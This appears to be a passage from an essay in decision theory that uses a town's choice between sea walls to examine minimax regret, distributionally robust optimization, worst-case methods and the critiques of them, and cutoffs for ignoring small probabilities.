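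Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, illustrate the case for regret with a newspaper seller who buys copies at 0.1 and sells them at 2. In the reference model, demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The seller orders about 117 copies if she trusts the model and about 112 if she maximises her worst-case expected profit over a neighbourhood of it. The larger order earns more under most of the normal distributions in that neighbourhood. Its advantage when it does better is also much larger than its shortfall when it does worse, because a missed sale costs her far more than an unsold paper.

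They also prove that regret often gives no reason to depart from the reference model. The minimax regret choice is nearly the same as the model's best choice if the neighbourhood is small, losses vary smoothly with the uncertain quantity and the model has only one best choice. For some quadratic losses, the two choices are the same at any radius. In a problem with linear costs, *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (2024) finds that the recommended choice moves from the reference model's choice towards the ordinary minimax regret choice as the radius grows.

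The disadvantage of minimising regret is weaker protection against the worst case. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) points out that a regret-minimising decision can do worse in that case than trusting the model. Fiechtner and Blanchet accept that a larger neighbourhood can make their seller bolder, and think it should when she has more to gain than to lose. The lost protection may be small in practice, since *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal LQR with Common Stage-Law Ambiguity* (2026) reports a substantial cut in worst-case regret for a fairly modest rise in worst-case cost in tests on a liquidation problem. A town that fears ruin would still have reason to minimise worst-case cost instead.

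### A deluge with zero probability stays out

If the reference model gives the deluge zero probability, the ratio p/q in the formula has a zero denominator, and D is infinite for any p above zero. Every model that gives the deluge a positive probability is therefore outside the neighbourhood, however large the radius. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) states the general rule that an event with zero probability in the reference model has zero probability in every model in a neighbourhood of this type. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) makes the same point about the worst-case distribution, which reweights outcomes already in the reference distribution and adds no new ones.

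This can happen by accident, because analysts often represent a model by a batch of simulated futures and then reweight those futures. If a deluge has a chance of one in a thousand, a batch of 1,000 futures has about a 37 per cent chance of containing none, in which case the town will plan as if deluges were impossible.

Reversing the order of the two distributions avoids the problem. The likelihood cutoff in the last section uses the relative entropy of the observed frequencies from each candidate distribution. This stays finite when the records contain no deluge, so the cutoff could admit a 17 per cent chance of one after ten dry records.

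A Wasserstein neighbourhood can also include the deluge when the reference model gave it no chance, provided the analyst has listed it as a possible outcome. Suppose the deluge would raise the water 3 metres above the dry future's highest tide. Moving one third of the probability by 3 metres gives a distance of 1 metre, so any larger radius includes distributions that favour the high wall. The town then has to justify its choice of radius, but a radius in metres at least has a physical meaning.

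### Setting the radius by what a test would confuse

A radius of 0.40 is hard for most people to interpret, so Hansen and Sargent use detection-error probabilities in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*. The analyst compares the reference model with an alternative and picks whichever makes a set of records more likely. This test can lead the analyst to pick the alternative when the reference model is true, or the reverse. The detection-error probability is the average of the two error rates. It is 50 per cent when the test is no better than guessing and close to zero when the models are easy to tell apart. The analyst keeps only the alternatives for which this probability is reasonably high. Barlevy describes the aim as leaving out models that historical data could easily reject.

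Suppose the town has records from ten similar towns. To compare a 5 per cent chance of a deluge with a one-third chance, the test picks one third if at least two towns had a deluge. It is wrong 8.6 per cent of the time if the true chance is 5 per cent and 10.4 per cent if it is one third, an average of 9.5 per cent. If the town keeps only alternatives with a detection-error probability of at least 10 per cent, it narrowly excludes the one-third chance.

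| Number of records | Highest probability of a deluge kept | Radius | Worst-case expected cost | Distribution-by-distribution regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.00 | High | High |
| 1 | 85% | 2.13 | High | High |
| 5 | 51% | 0.85 | High | Low |
| 10 | 32.5% | 0.38 | Low | Low |
| 100 | 12% | 0.04 | Low | Low |

The calculation uses only the number of records, not their contents. If five of the ten towns had been flooded, the town would need a new reference model, not a different radius. Someone also has to choose the 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, with ten records, the neighbourhood would include any chance of a deluge up to 46 per cent, and a planner who minimises worst-case expected cost would build the high wall.

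With no records, the test is no better than guessing, so it excludes nothing. Barlevy observes that history may be too short to show how likely some scenarios are, especially those possible in theory that have never occurred. Rare events remain a problem even with plenty of records. With a hundred records, a test choosing between a chance of one in a thousand and one in a hundred would be wrong about 23 per cent of the time, and if the disaster is large enough, that tenfold difference could determine what to build.

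A further difficulty is that Hansen and Sargent themselves assume that nobody can learn about misspecification from past data, because a model may go wrong in the future in ways it did not before. If so, a test on past data can limit only the errors that were already there.

Where data are lacking, the analyst can look at the worst-case distribution directly. Watson and Holmes suggest checking how its weight is spread over the simulated futures, and being wary if nearly all of it falls on a few of the worst. But this requires judging whether the worst case is believable, as critics of the method have always wanted.

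### The objections of Svensson and Sims

The Swedish economist Lars Svensson thought that the choice of models did most of the work. Svensson (2000), in *Robust Control Made Simple*, considers a central bank that wants stable inflation. It does not know γ, the share of this year's inflation that carries over to the next, or α, the strength of its own influence on prices. It knows only that γ lies between γ₁ and γ₂ and that α lies between α₁ and α₂. If the bank cares only about inflation, the policy with the best worst case is to respond to each point of inflation with a strength of

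(γ₁ + γ₂) / (α₁ + α₂).

The formula uses only the ends of the ranges, as in Zachary's model of flood protection. If the bank puts γ between 0.6 and 1.0 and α between 0.4 and 0.6, the answer is 1.6. If it raises the upper limit on γ to 1.2, the answer becomes 1.8. Economists had presented robust control as needing fewer prior assumptions than Bayesian analysis. Svensson replied that the assumptions about the feasible set become crucial. He added that a Bayesian might find the models on the boundary exceedingly unlikely, in which case "highly unlikely models can come to dominate the outcome".

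Barlevy answers that the policymaker adopted the method because he couldn't assign probabilities to the models, so nobody can call the worst one unlikely. He also notes that a policy chosen for the worst case is usually close to the best one in similar cases, so it is not tailored to a single freak event. His first answer is weaker for an entropy neighbourhood than for a list of models, because the town does have a model, which gives a figure of 5 per cent, and trusts it enough to build the set around it. But the model doesn't give the probability that it is wrong, so Svensson can't get the probability of the boundary directly from it.

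The American economist Christopher Sims went further in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001). He calls worst-case methods a shortcut, useful for suggesting beliefs that a decision maker had not considered. He says the decision maker should then work out which beliefs would justify the recommended policy, and discard the recommendation if those beliefs make no sense. The high wall minimises expected cost only for someone who puts the chance of a deluge at one third or more. If the town's engineers find that figure absurd, Sims would have them ignore the recommendation.

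Hansen and Sargent agree that the worst-case probabilities deserve inspection, but deny that they are anyone's beliefs, because they depend on what is at stake. In one of their examples, a person must decide which of two models is correct. When nothing restricts the opponent and both correct answers are worth the same, the worst-case probability of the first model is 0.50. If correctly choosing the second model is worth half as much, that probability falls to 0.22, although the evidence is the same. This is a fair reason not to treat the worst case as a forecast. But Sims's check still applies, because a town that rejects every probability above one third must explain why it is paying for the high wall.

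The check is not always possible. Barlevy describes a hiker who knows that a straight road lies exactly one mile away but has forgotten the direction. If he walks a mile and then follows a circle around his starting point, he may have to walk 7.28 miles. The route with the shortest worst case is at most about 6.40 miles long. No set of probabilities for the road's direction would make that route the shortest on average, so there is no belief to check.

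Sims also objects that worst-case rules violate the sure-thing principle, which says that if you would prefer one option whether or not an event happens, you should prefer it before you know whether it will. People who break this principle can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose them money. Barlevy regards this as a matter of taste and says a policymaker who understands the danger and keeps to his choice has made no mistake.

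Sims's most damaging complaint is that the neighbourhoods are too narrow where uncertainty matters most. The monetary studies he reviewed allowed for errors in a model's coefficients but took for granted that the central bank could always control deflation, and made equally firm assumptions about how inflation affects output in the long run. He thought these questions were much more important than the coefficients, and feared that talk of robustness would distract people from them. A town would make the same mistake if it carefully varied the frequency of storms in its model but never considered undersea landslides.

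A larger radius doesn't help if the reference model has no landslides in it. In conference slides, Sargent (2019) starts instead with several models and adds the distributions statistically close to any of them. The town could include a landslide model in such a set, but only if somebody had already thought the landslide plausible enough to model.

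## Does excluding a scenario amount to a probability judgment?

If the town leaves landslides out of its models because nobody thinks one is likely, it has arguably relied on a probability without stating it. Wheatcroft and colleagues raise this objection to the ordinary form of minimax regret. They write that an analyst who omits a scenario as unlikely has already built "some assumption about the likelihood of a scenario" into the decision. They contrast this with National Grid's claim that the method is "independent of the probabilities of the various potential future outcomes".

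The full argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Analysts exclude some scenarios because they think them too unlikely.
2. Anyone who judges a scenario too unlikely has made a probability judgment.
3. Excluding a scenario can change which option minimax regret picks.
4. Minimax regret with a plausibility cutoff therefore depends on subjective probability.

The conclusion follows only if all the premises are true of the same scenario. Suppose a town excludes a mild storm because it is too unlikely, and a flood because its description contradicts itself. If only the flood would have changed the town's choice, neither exclusion makes that choice depend on a probability. In practice, one scenario often satisfies all the premises, because extreme scenarios tend to determine the choice and people tend to find them unlikely.

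### Reasons other than likelihood

Analysts can exclude some scenarios without judging how likely they are. A flood whose description contradicts itself has probability zero under every probability distribution, so excluding it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. An analyst can also drop a version of the dry future in which the harbour is busier, even if that version is nearly certain, because each wall costs the same as in the original dry future.

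Scenarios that lack a known mechanism are harder to classify. Some versions of the precautionary principle exclude such scenarios, and Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, counts minimax regret among precautionary rules. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a version that restricts an activity if "a scientifically plausible mechanism exists" by which it could cause a catastrophe. That condition doesn't refer to the probability of the catastrophe.

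A planner might exclude floods that have no known mechanism for either of two reasons. She may think such floods hardly ever happen, in which case she is using the missing mechanism as evidence of a low probability. Or she may think that a public body should act only on dangers that outsiders can check, much as a court may exclude hearsay that the judge believes. To find out which, we can ask what she would do if unexplained floods struck ten neighbouring towns. If she would add such a flood to her list of scenarios, her reason was likelihood. If she would still leave it out, she is not making a probability judgment, but the same rule would have led her to ignore Semmelweis's evidence about unwashed hands, which lacked an accepted mechanism.

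Analysts who publish their reasons for excluding scenarios often cite likelihood, as the US reactor study and the panel behind the latest climate scenarios did. The US National Assessment, by contrast, chose its climate models partly by which runs would be ready in time. That criterion involved no judgment of likelihood, but it is hardly a better basis for a decision than an expert's opinion.

### Whether "too unlikely" implies a number

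A planner who calls the deluge too unlikely to plan for has judged its likelihood, but she hasn't given it a probability. If her cutoff is 1 per cent, her judgment is consistent with any probability below that. If she has no particular cutoff in mind, the range is even vaguer.

Ranking scenarios by likelihood can leave just as much open. Suppose the town thinks the dry future is at least as likely as the storm from the first section, and the storm at least as likely as the deluge. The deluge can then have any probability up to one third. If all three are equally likely, the low wall costs 80 on average and the high wall costs 70. If their probabilities are 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the low wall costs only 51 on average, so the ranking doesn't settle which wall is cheaper.

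The planner's judgment becomes numerical once she compares the deluge with games of chance. If she thinks it less likely than five heads in a row but more likely than ten, she has put its probability between about 0.1 and 3.1 per cent. In Savage's theory, personal probabilities come from comparisons like these, and someone who could make every such comparison would arrive at a single probability. But Savage admitted that he could determine his own probability that the next president would be a Democrat "only roughly".

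Comparative judgments also have to obey the rules of probability. Savage imagines a person who regards all 32 results of five coin tosses as equally likely, but thinks that getting four or five heads is more probable than getting heads on the first two tosses. The probabilities are 6/32 and 8/32, so he has contradicted himself even if he never worked them out. A town would make the same kind of mistake if it excluded a storm surge as too unlikely but kept a tsunami that it thought was even less likely.

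Savage criticised the view that a person may, at his own discretion, choose an event of sufficiently small objective probability and treat it as impossible. He said its supporters "embrace subjective ideas, but only gingerly". The same criticism could be made of many plausibility cutoffs. But a planner whose evidence supports only "less than 1 per cent" isn't being timid if she declines to give a more precise probability.

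The premise is therefore true if a "probability judgment" is any judgment about how likely something is, and false if it has to be a number. The argument shows that the town's choice can depend on somebody's rough opinion of the deluge. It doesn't show that the choice depends on a probability distribution over all the scenarios, which is what users of minimax regret usually say they are avoiding. (Someone who accepts Levi's or Spohn's account of plausibility might deny making even a rough judgment of likelihood, but not if "too unlikely" is the stated reason.)

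### Exclusions that change nothing

Whether excluding a scenario changes the choice depends on the size of the regrets. With the dry future and the deluge on the list, the largest regret is 80 for the low wall and 40 for the high wall, so the town builds the high wall. Adding an excluded scenario could change that choice only if the high wall's regret in it were above 80. The town can therefore leave out all other scenarios where the high wall's regret is 80 or less, however likely they are, and still build the high wall.

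If the list contains only the dry future, adding a flood changes the town's choice only if the low wall's regret in that flood is above 40. Suppose a moderate flood would cost the town 100 behind the low wall and 70 behind the high one. The low wall's regret is then 30, so the town builds the low wall whether or not the flood is on the list, and it doesn't need to decide whether that flood is plausible.

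An analyst can restore the excluded scenarios and report which of them would have changed the recommendation, so that critics can concentrate on those. This check can't cover scenarios that nobody thought of, and an exclusion that doesn't change the recommendation may still change the guaranteed limit on regret. If the high wall has a regret of 60 in an excluded scenario, the town still builds it, but its maximum regret is 60, not the 40 in the analysis.

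### Implied probability and Wald's theorem

A critic can also ignore what the analysts were thinking and infer a probability from the town's choice. An implied probability is one at which minimising expected cost would lead to the same choice as the probability-free rule. The two walls have the same expected cost when the deluge has a probability of one third. The low wall has the lower expected cost below that probability, and the high wall does above it. So a town that excludes the deluge and builds the low wall isn't necessarily acting as if deluges were impossible, because it could make the same choice while thinking a deluge has a 20 per cent chance.

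Abraham Wald proved a general result of this kind. One option dominates another if it costs no more in any scenario and less in at least one, and an option is admissible if nothing dominates it. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) states the result for a finite list of scenarios: every admissible option has the lowest expected cost under some probability distribution. Conversely, an option is admissible if it has the lowest expected cost under a distribution that gives every scenario a positive probability.

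The proof is geometric. We can plot each wall as a point, with its cost in the dry future on the horizontal axis and its cost in the deluge on the vertical axis. The low wall is at (30, 150) and the high wall at (70, 70). If the town may also choose by lottery, it can reach every point on the line between them. In general, the options and lotteries together form a convex shape, and the admissible ones lie on its lower left edge. At any point on that edge, we can draw a line that touches the shape without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the probabilities. The line through the two walls falls by 2 for every 1 it moves to the right, which corresponds to odds of 2 to 1 against the deluge, or a one-third probability that it happens.

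The theorem depends on the lotteries. Suppose the town could build a poorly designed medium wall that costs 60 in the dry future and 100 in a deluge. Its regret is 30 in both futures, while the largest regret is 80 for the low wall and 40 for the high wall, so minimax regret picks the medium wall. But the medium wall is cheaper on average than the high wall only if the probability of a deluge is below 25 per cent, and cheaper than the low wall only if it is above 37.5 per cent, so no probability makes it the cheapest of the three. A lottery with a two-thirds chance of the high wall and a one-third chance of the low wall would cost less on average than the medium wall in both futures. Since towns don't choose sea walls by lottery, minimax regret can lead a real town to a choice with no implied probability.

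The connection also weakens when the list is infinite, for example when every possible surge height counts as a scenario. Duanmu and Roy explain that there may then be no ordinary probability distribution under which an admissible option is best. Statisticians have repaired the theorem with limits of distributions, or with weights whose total is infinite. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) repairs it by giving every scenario a positive weight that may be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. An infinitesimal weight is hard to interpret as anyone's judgment of how likely a flood is.

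Excluding the deluge amounts to giving it a probability of zero in one case. Suppose the town can add a drain to the low wall at no extra cost, and the drain would save 10 in a deluge. If the deluge isn't on the list, the two versions of the wall tie, and the town may build the one without the drain. That choice minimises expected cost only if the deluge has no chance of happening. The town can avoid this mistake by using the excluded scenarios to break ties.

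### "Acts as if" and "believes that"

A town that builds the high wall acts as if the deluge had a probability of at least one third, but it doesn't follow that anyone there believes this. Even if belief is nothing more than a pattern of choices, as a critic might reply, a single choice isn't enough to establish one. Savage's theory comes close to the critic's view, since he thought that probability was about consistent action under uncertainty.

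Suppose the town uses minimax regret for two further decisions and treats each one separately. An insurer offers a policy that costs 48 and pays 100 in a deluge. Buying it has a regret of 48 in the dry future, and refusing it has a regret of 52 in a deluge, so the town buys it. Minimizing expected cost would lead to the same choice only if the probability of a deluge were at least 48 per cent. The town can also build the better medium wall from the section on credal sets, which costs 45 in the dry future and 100 in a deluge. It builds that wall because the wall's largest regret is only 30. Minimizing expected cost would lead to this choice only if the probability were between about 23 and 45 per cent. No single probability is consistent with both decisions, so we can't infer from them a probability that the town holds.

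Implied probabilities also change with the costs. If the town may use a lottery, minimax regret gives the high wall a two-thirds chance, and a planner who minimised expected cost would accept that lottery only if the deluge had a probability of exactly one third. If a deluge behind the low wall cost 310 instead of 150, the implied probability would fall to one seventh without any new information about the weather. Hansen and Sargent made a similar point about their worst-case probabilities.

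Another problem is that almost any sensible behaviour fits some probability. Kuzmics (2017) writes in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* that someone who follows Wald's approach always chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, even though her preferences may not agree with that theory. This includes someone who uses Wald's worst-case rule, which was designed to work without probabilities. Zambrano shows in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory* that an observer who knows neither a person's payoffs nor her beliefs can explain any sequence of actions as maximising expected utility. That result matters less for public planning, where the costs are usually known, but it shows that saying someone acts "as if" she were maximising expected utility can mean very little.

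Nehring (2016) concludes that a representation theorem, which proves that certain behaviour fits a formula, redescribes the behaviour without explaining it. The explanation may be a policy of caution. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes the idea that people who can't assign sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. They needn't believe that the probabilities are unfavourable.

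An experiment suggests that some people find such caution reasonable on reflection. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2024) reports that clearer explanations of a decision moved participants towards the choices predicted by models of ambiguity aversion (a dislike of unknown odds), whether or not those choices also fitted expected utility. But participants' behaviour also reflected an incomplete understanding of the problem, which is another reason not to infer beliefs from a single choice.

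An implied probability is still useful for Sims's check, which can force the town to defend the high wall as a precaution rather than as the cheaper wall on average. But the check applies whether or not the town used a cutoff, because its choice has an implied probability whether it keeps the deluge on the list or removes it. Wald's theorem therefore gives no special reason to object to excluding scenarios, and critics of cutoffs have to rely on the argument in numbered steps.

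### Mogensen and Thorstad on counting futures

Philosophers have made a related charge against robust satisficing, a rule that Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND recommend under deep uncertainty. A planner who follows it looks for an option that does acceptably well across a wide range of plausible futures, rather than the best option for a single forecast. For example, Robalino and Lempert studied carbon taxes and technology subsidies by limiting each uncertain quantity to a plausible range, selecting 1,611 combinations of values, and looking for policies with low regret across them. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) ask whether this approach depends on probabilities after all.

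Planners want robustness because the policy that is best on their best guess may be disastrous under other distributions that the evidence allows. But the same worry applies to rules such as maxmin expected utility, which base the choice on one extreme distribution, however many others would favor a different policy. Anyone who objects this way assumes that one policy can do well on *more* of the distributions than its rival does. There are usually infinitely many distributions, so she needs a measure of how large the set is on which each policy does well.

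Which wall the town builds can depend on the choice of measure. Robust satisficing derives from a rule that Starr proposed in 1966, which gives every probability assignment equal weight and picks the option that is best under the largest share of them. The high wall is cheaper whenever p, the probability of a deluge, is above one third. That is two thirds of the range from 0 to 1, so Starr's rule picks the high wall. Suppose, though, that a deluge requires both a storm and an exceptional tide, which are independent and each have probability q, so that p = q². If the town gives equal weight to every value of q instead, the high wall is cheaper only when q is above about 0.58. That is 42 per cent of the range, so the town builds the low wall.

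A measure over distributions looks very much like a second-order probability, and Savage had an argument against those, which he credited to Max Woodbury. Suppose the town gives a weight of 75 per cent to the view that the deluge has a 10 per cent chance, and 25 per cent to the view that it has a 50 per cent chance. The average is

0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.20.

The town now has a single "composite" probability of 20 per cent, which is what it hoped to avoid by using second-order probabilities. If it is unsure of the weights, it can put third-order probabilities over them, but Savage saw no natural place to stop, and averaging would still produce a single number.

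Mogensen and Thorstad support the averaging step with a principle of deference. Suppose the evidence justifies exactly one probability for the deluge, but the planner doesn't know which. If she learned that it was 10 per cent, she should adopt 10 per cent as her own. Until she learns this, the laws of probability require her own probability to be the average of the candidates. They note that Dorst rejects the principle for people who know their own degrees of confidence. Skyrms and Sahlin replied to Savage that the spread of the second-order probabilities can matter as well as their average. A cautious town might treat a well-established 20 per cent differently from an average of 10 and 50. Mogensen and Thorstad don't dispute this. They claim only that anyone with precise second-order probabilities is committed to a precise first-order one.

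They then reply on behalf of robust satisficing that probabilities apply to a set of possibilities of which exactly one is realised. But on the philosopher James Joyce's view, the right response to incomplete evidence is to hold the whole credal set, no single member of which is correct. A measure on the set then describes the size of its parts, as square miles describe the size of a county. It doesn't describe how likely each member is to be true, so it can't be used to average the members as Savage's argument requires.

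Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how persuasive this is. Writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that one of them is correct. The measure may also appeal to people only because they tacitly treat it as a probability.

The reply is even harder to defend when planners count scenarios, because exactly one future will happen. In 1972 Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta proposed judging a first decision by the share of acceptable long-run outcomes that it leaves open. They noted that this is equivalent to treating all the outcomes as equally likely and valuing each acceptable one at 1 and the rest at 0. The count also depends on how the planner divides up the possibilities. In Savage's example, an urn holds two white balls, two black balls or one of each. The chance of one of each is one third if the three mixtures are equally likely, but one half if the four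 possible orders of drawing the two balls are equally likely.

Minimax regret avoids most of this because it doesn't count scenarios, so the analyst needs no measure of how many favour each wall. Savage's argument doesn't involve averaging either, since a scenario is either on the list or off it. Likewise, a distribution is either in a credal set or not, although with two options and two states, minimising the maximum regret across the distributions leads to the same choice as using the midpoint of the probability range.

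But part of Mogensen and Thorstad's argument still applies. Exactly one future will happen, so a planner who drops a scenario as too unlikely is making a judgment about the world, not just choosing how to represent her evidence. An analyst who removes a distribution from a credal set can say that the evidence rules it out without calling the distribution improbable. But if he removes every distribution that gives the deluge more than a 50 per cent chance, he has explicitly capped its probability at 50 per cent.

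Minimax regret doesn't count scenarios, so one or two extreme ones can determine its answer. Mogensen and Thorstad's complaint about rules that follow one or two extreme distributions therefore applies to it in full. Its users don't need a measure over all the scenarios, but they have to judge whether the extreme ones are likely enough to include.

### The moderate reply

Defenders of minimax regret can accept this and reply that they objected to the demand for a single precise distribution, not to all judgments of likelihood. This fairly describes much of the literature. Mogensen and Thorstad report that a main concern of analysts who work on deep uncertainty is that nobody should have to express severe uncertainty as a unique distribution. Lempert and colleagues accepted probabilities for physical quantities such as climate sensitivity but rejected them for emissions.

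The distinction is useful when experts disagree. Suppose three engineers put the chance of a deluge at one in a thousand, one in ten thousand and one in a million. They do not agree on a distribution, but they all agree that the chance is below 1 per cent. A town that excludes the deluge for this reason relies on a judgment they share and does not have to choose between their estimates.

Accepting this reply means conceding that National Grid was wrong to call the method independent of probabilities, at least when analysts use likelihood to decide which outcomes are credible, and that such analysts aren't deeply uncertain in the strictest sense. Mogensen and Thorstad quote an encyclopedia entry, co-written by Lempert, that defines deep uncertainty as listing plausible alternatives "without being able to rank the alternatives in terms of perceived likelihood". A planner who excludes the deluge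 as too unlikely has ranked it below every scenario she keeps. She could still say that she can't rank the scenarios she keeps, or use RAND's broader definition, which requires only that people don't know or can't agree on the probabilities.

Her position may then seem odd, because she is confident that the deluge is too unlikely to count, yet claims to have no idea whether a storm is more likely than a dry future. This can make sense if she has a reason specific to the deluge for excluding it. For example, the depth of the bay may limit how high a surge can get without affecting how often storms will come. But if she excluded the deluge on a general impression of the climate, she can probably infer something about storms from that impression too, and she needs a reason to ignore it.

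A further difficulty, according to Wheatcroft and colleagues, is that once an analysis contains information about likelihood, one has to ask how to use it better. A cutoff uses this information very crudely. If the town excludes anything with a chance below 1 per cent, it builds the low wall when it puts the chance of the deluge at 0.9 per cent and the high wall when it puts it at 1.1 per cent. A planner who minimised expected cost would build the low wall in both cases and would not switch until the chance reached 33 per cent.

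## Where to draw the line

Suppose minimax regret needs a cutoff, because otherwise the worst imaginable flood would determine which wall the town builds. The town still has to choose where to set that cutoff. Philosophers and risk analysts have debated a similar question about the de minimis principle, which holds that people may ignore a risk if it is small enough.

*In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, by the philosopher Martin Smith, illustrates the principle's appeal with a shopper choosing between two grocery shops. The road to one passes closer to some embassies, so if he takes it he is slightly more likely to hit an envoy's car, wreck urgent peace talks and set off a nuclear war. In an expected-cost calculation, that possibility could outweigh the prices and the distance. Smith thinks the shopper may ignore it. The philosopher Petra Kosonen calls this policy probability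 discounting. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, she describes it as a response to cases like Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises to use magic to provide an enormous reward.

### Abrupt thresholds

With a 1 per cent cutoff, a tiny change in the estimated chance of a deluge can switch the town from the low wall to the high one. Any rule for choosing between two walls has to switch somewhere, so the switch is a problem only if the walls' expected costs are far apart at that point. At 1.1 per cent, the low wall costs about 31 on average and the high wall costs 70, so the town's expected cost more than doubles when its estimate rises above the cutoff. A planner who minimises expected cost switches where the two walls cost the same on average, so a small error in the estimate there does almost no harm.

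The jump remains even if the town can build a wall of any height, because in Zachary's model one extreme future that passes the cutoff can more than double the recommended height.

A cutoff that suits one flood may not suit another. Suppose a great flood would cost the town 10,030 with the low wall and 70 with the high one. The low wall's expected cost is then 30 + 10,000p, and the high wall is cheaper once p exceeds 0.4 per cent. A 1 per cent cutoff is too high for this flood and much too low for the deluge. The town could set a separate cutoff for each flood at its break-even probability, but in these examples it would then be minimising expected cost.

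In 2002 Martin Peterson asked why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of 1.0 in a million but not one of 1.00001 in a million. According to Lundgren and Stefánsson's *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), he concluded that the limit is vague, with clear cases on either side. That may be a good account of the word "negligible", but a town whose estimate falls between the clear cases can't use a vague limit to choose which wall to build.

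Lundgren and Stefánsson add that even the clear cases depend on context. They imagine a world of 10²⁰ people, where a one-in-a-trillion lifetime risk of death would kill about 100 million. Peterson had thought nobody would doubt that a risk that small is negligible.

### Splitting a catastrophe into variants

Suppose the deluge has a 10 per cent chance, and an analyst replaces it on the list with twenty equally likely versions that differ only in the direction of the storm. Each version has a 0.5 per cent chance, so a 1 per cent cutoff removes all twenty and the town builds the low wall. If the analyst had listed the deluge as one scenario, it would have passed the cutoff and the town would have built the high wall. If the analyst also splits the dry future into a hundred versions with a 0.9 per cent chance each, nothing is left on the list. Minimax regret without a cutoff doesn't have this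 problem, because it ignores duplicates.

Someone could exploit such a cutoff. Suppose the town has insurance that pays 80 in a deluge, and the insurer offers a rebate of 0.01 to stop covering storms from one of the twenty directions. Under the cutoff, the town ignores that risk, so it accepts. The insurer then makes the same offer for each of the other directions. After twenty rebates, the town has received 0.2 and given up cover worth 8 on average.

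The analyst can avoid the problem by merging scenarios with the same costs before applying the cutoff. This works for the twenty deluges, but real floods differ in cost, so he has to decide how close two floods' costs must be to merge them.

Pruss (2022) suggests trimming low-probability outliers instead of neglecting every possibility with a small probability. For each wall, the town could rank the futures by regret and remove the worst until their combined probability reached 1 per cent. This would remove only two of the twenty deluges for the low wall, whose largest regret would still be 80. Trimming seems the better remedy, but it requires probabilities for the worst futures that can be added together, and the town adopted minimax regret partly to avoid supplying such probabilities.

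### Small risks that add up

The town may also exclude many unrelated risks. Suppose fifty independent causes, such as a landslide or a burst dam, each have a 0.9 per cent chance of producing a flood as costly as the deluge. The 1 per cent cutoff removes them all, and the town builds the low wall. But the chance that at least one of them produces such a flood is 36 per cent, which is enough to make the high wall cheaper on average.

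Risks also add up over time. If a deluge has a 0.5 per cent chance each year, it has a 39 per cent chance over a century. A town excludes the deluge if it applies its cutoff to single years, but includes it if it applies the cutoff to the life of the wall. The US reactor study uses a cutoff of one in a million per reactor per year. Across 100 reactors running for 40 years, each kind of accident it excludes could have a chance of up to about 0.4 per cent.

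Pruss proposes solving this by trimming the outcomes of whole policies instead of single decisions. The town would then assess "build the low wall and keep it for a century" as one option.

Lundgren and Stefánsson think this kind of move leads to a dilemma. If each small group in a population ignores a tiny risk of death, it can be almost certain that somebody will die, and an almost certain death isn't negligible. But if a regulator applies the cutoff to the whole population over time, she has to predict, for example, which other chemicals people will introduce later. Nobody can do that, so the cutoff no longer simplifies the decision. Terje Aven and a co-author answered that the cutoff is still useful in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren replied in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022).

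Despite the dilemma, ignoring a small risk can lead to the right choice. If a thousand towns each face a 0.9 per cent chance of a deluge, about nine can be expected to flood. Low walls are far cheaper overall, because high walls would waste about 40,000 in the dry towns to save about 720 in the flooded ones. But if each town could buy pumps for 0.5 that would save 100 in a deluge, the thousand towns would spend 500 to save about 900 on average. Every town that excludes the deluge from its analysis would still refuse the pumps.

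In *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, Kosonen accepts the mismatch between individuals and populations and uses it to challenge an argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The argument assumes that if one option gives every person a better prospect than another, it is better overall. That assumption can fail if people discount very small probabilities to zero. Each of a million people might ignore a one-in-a-million chance of a wonderful life, although a planner knows that one of them will have it. This helps Kosonen's case in population ethics, but it is a problem for a council, which could approve a project that every resident considers harmless and that is almost certain to kill one of them.

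### The price of having no cutoff

Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every alternative to cutoffs has an unattractive consequence too, so these problems may not be reason enough for the town to give up cutoffs altogether.

Suppose a person starts with a certain gain and makes a series of exchanges. Each exchange reduces the current chance of winning by 1% and multiplies the prize by ten, or by any larger number. Every exchange looks like an improvement, but after 1,375 of them the chance of winning is just under one in a million. In Beckstead and Thomas's terms, a person who thinks the final gamble is better than the certain gain is reckless, and one who refuses some exchange, however much it would increase the prize, is timid. The remaining option is to approve of every exchange but not of the whole series, which means denying that if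 A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

Francis writes in *Summary*, a short account of their paper, that it would be timid to let yourself run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because your lottery ticket might win.

A town with a 1 per cent cutoff is timid, because it treats a 0.9 per cent chance of total destruction as better than a 1.1 per cent chance of a flooded cellar. Minimising expected cost is reckless if there is no limit on how bad a flood can be, and minimax regret without a cutoff is even more reckless, because the flood's probability never matters. The strange results of a cutoff are therefore not enough to refute it, but they count against a high one, since a town that ignores only chances below one in a billion will seldom face such bad trades.

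### Cutoffs that claim to use no probabilities

Smith's own cutoff is based on abnormality. A future is abnormal to the extent that it would need special explanation, given the evidence. For example, if a bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes took longer, that would need an explanation, such as a breakdown, whereas an opponent's good hand at poker would just be bad luck.

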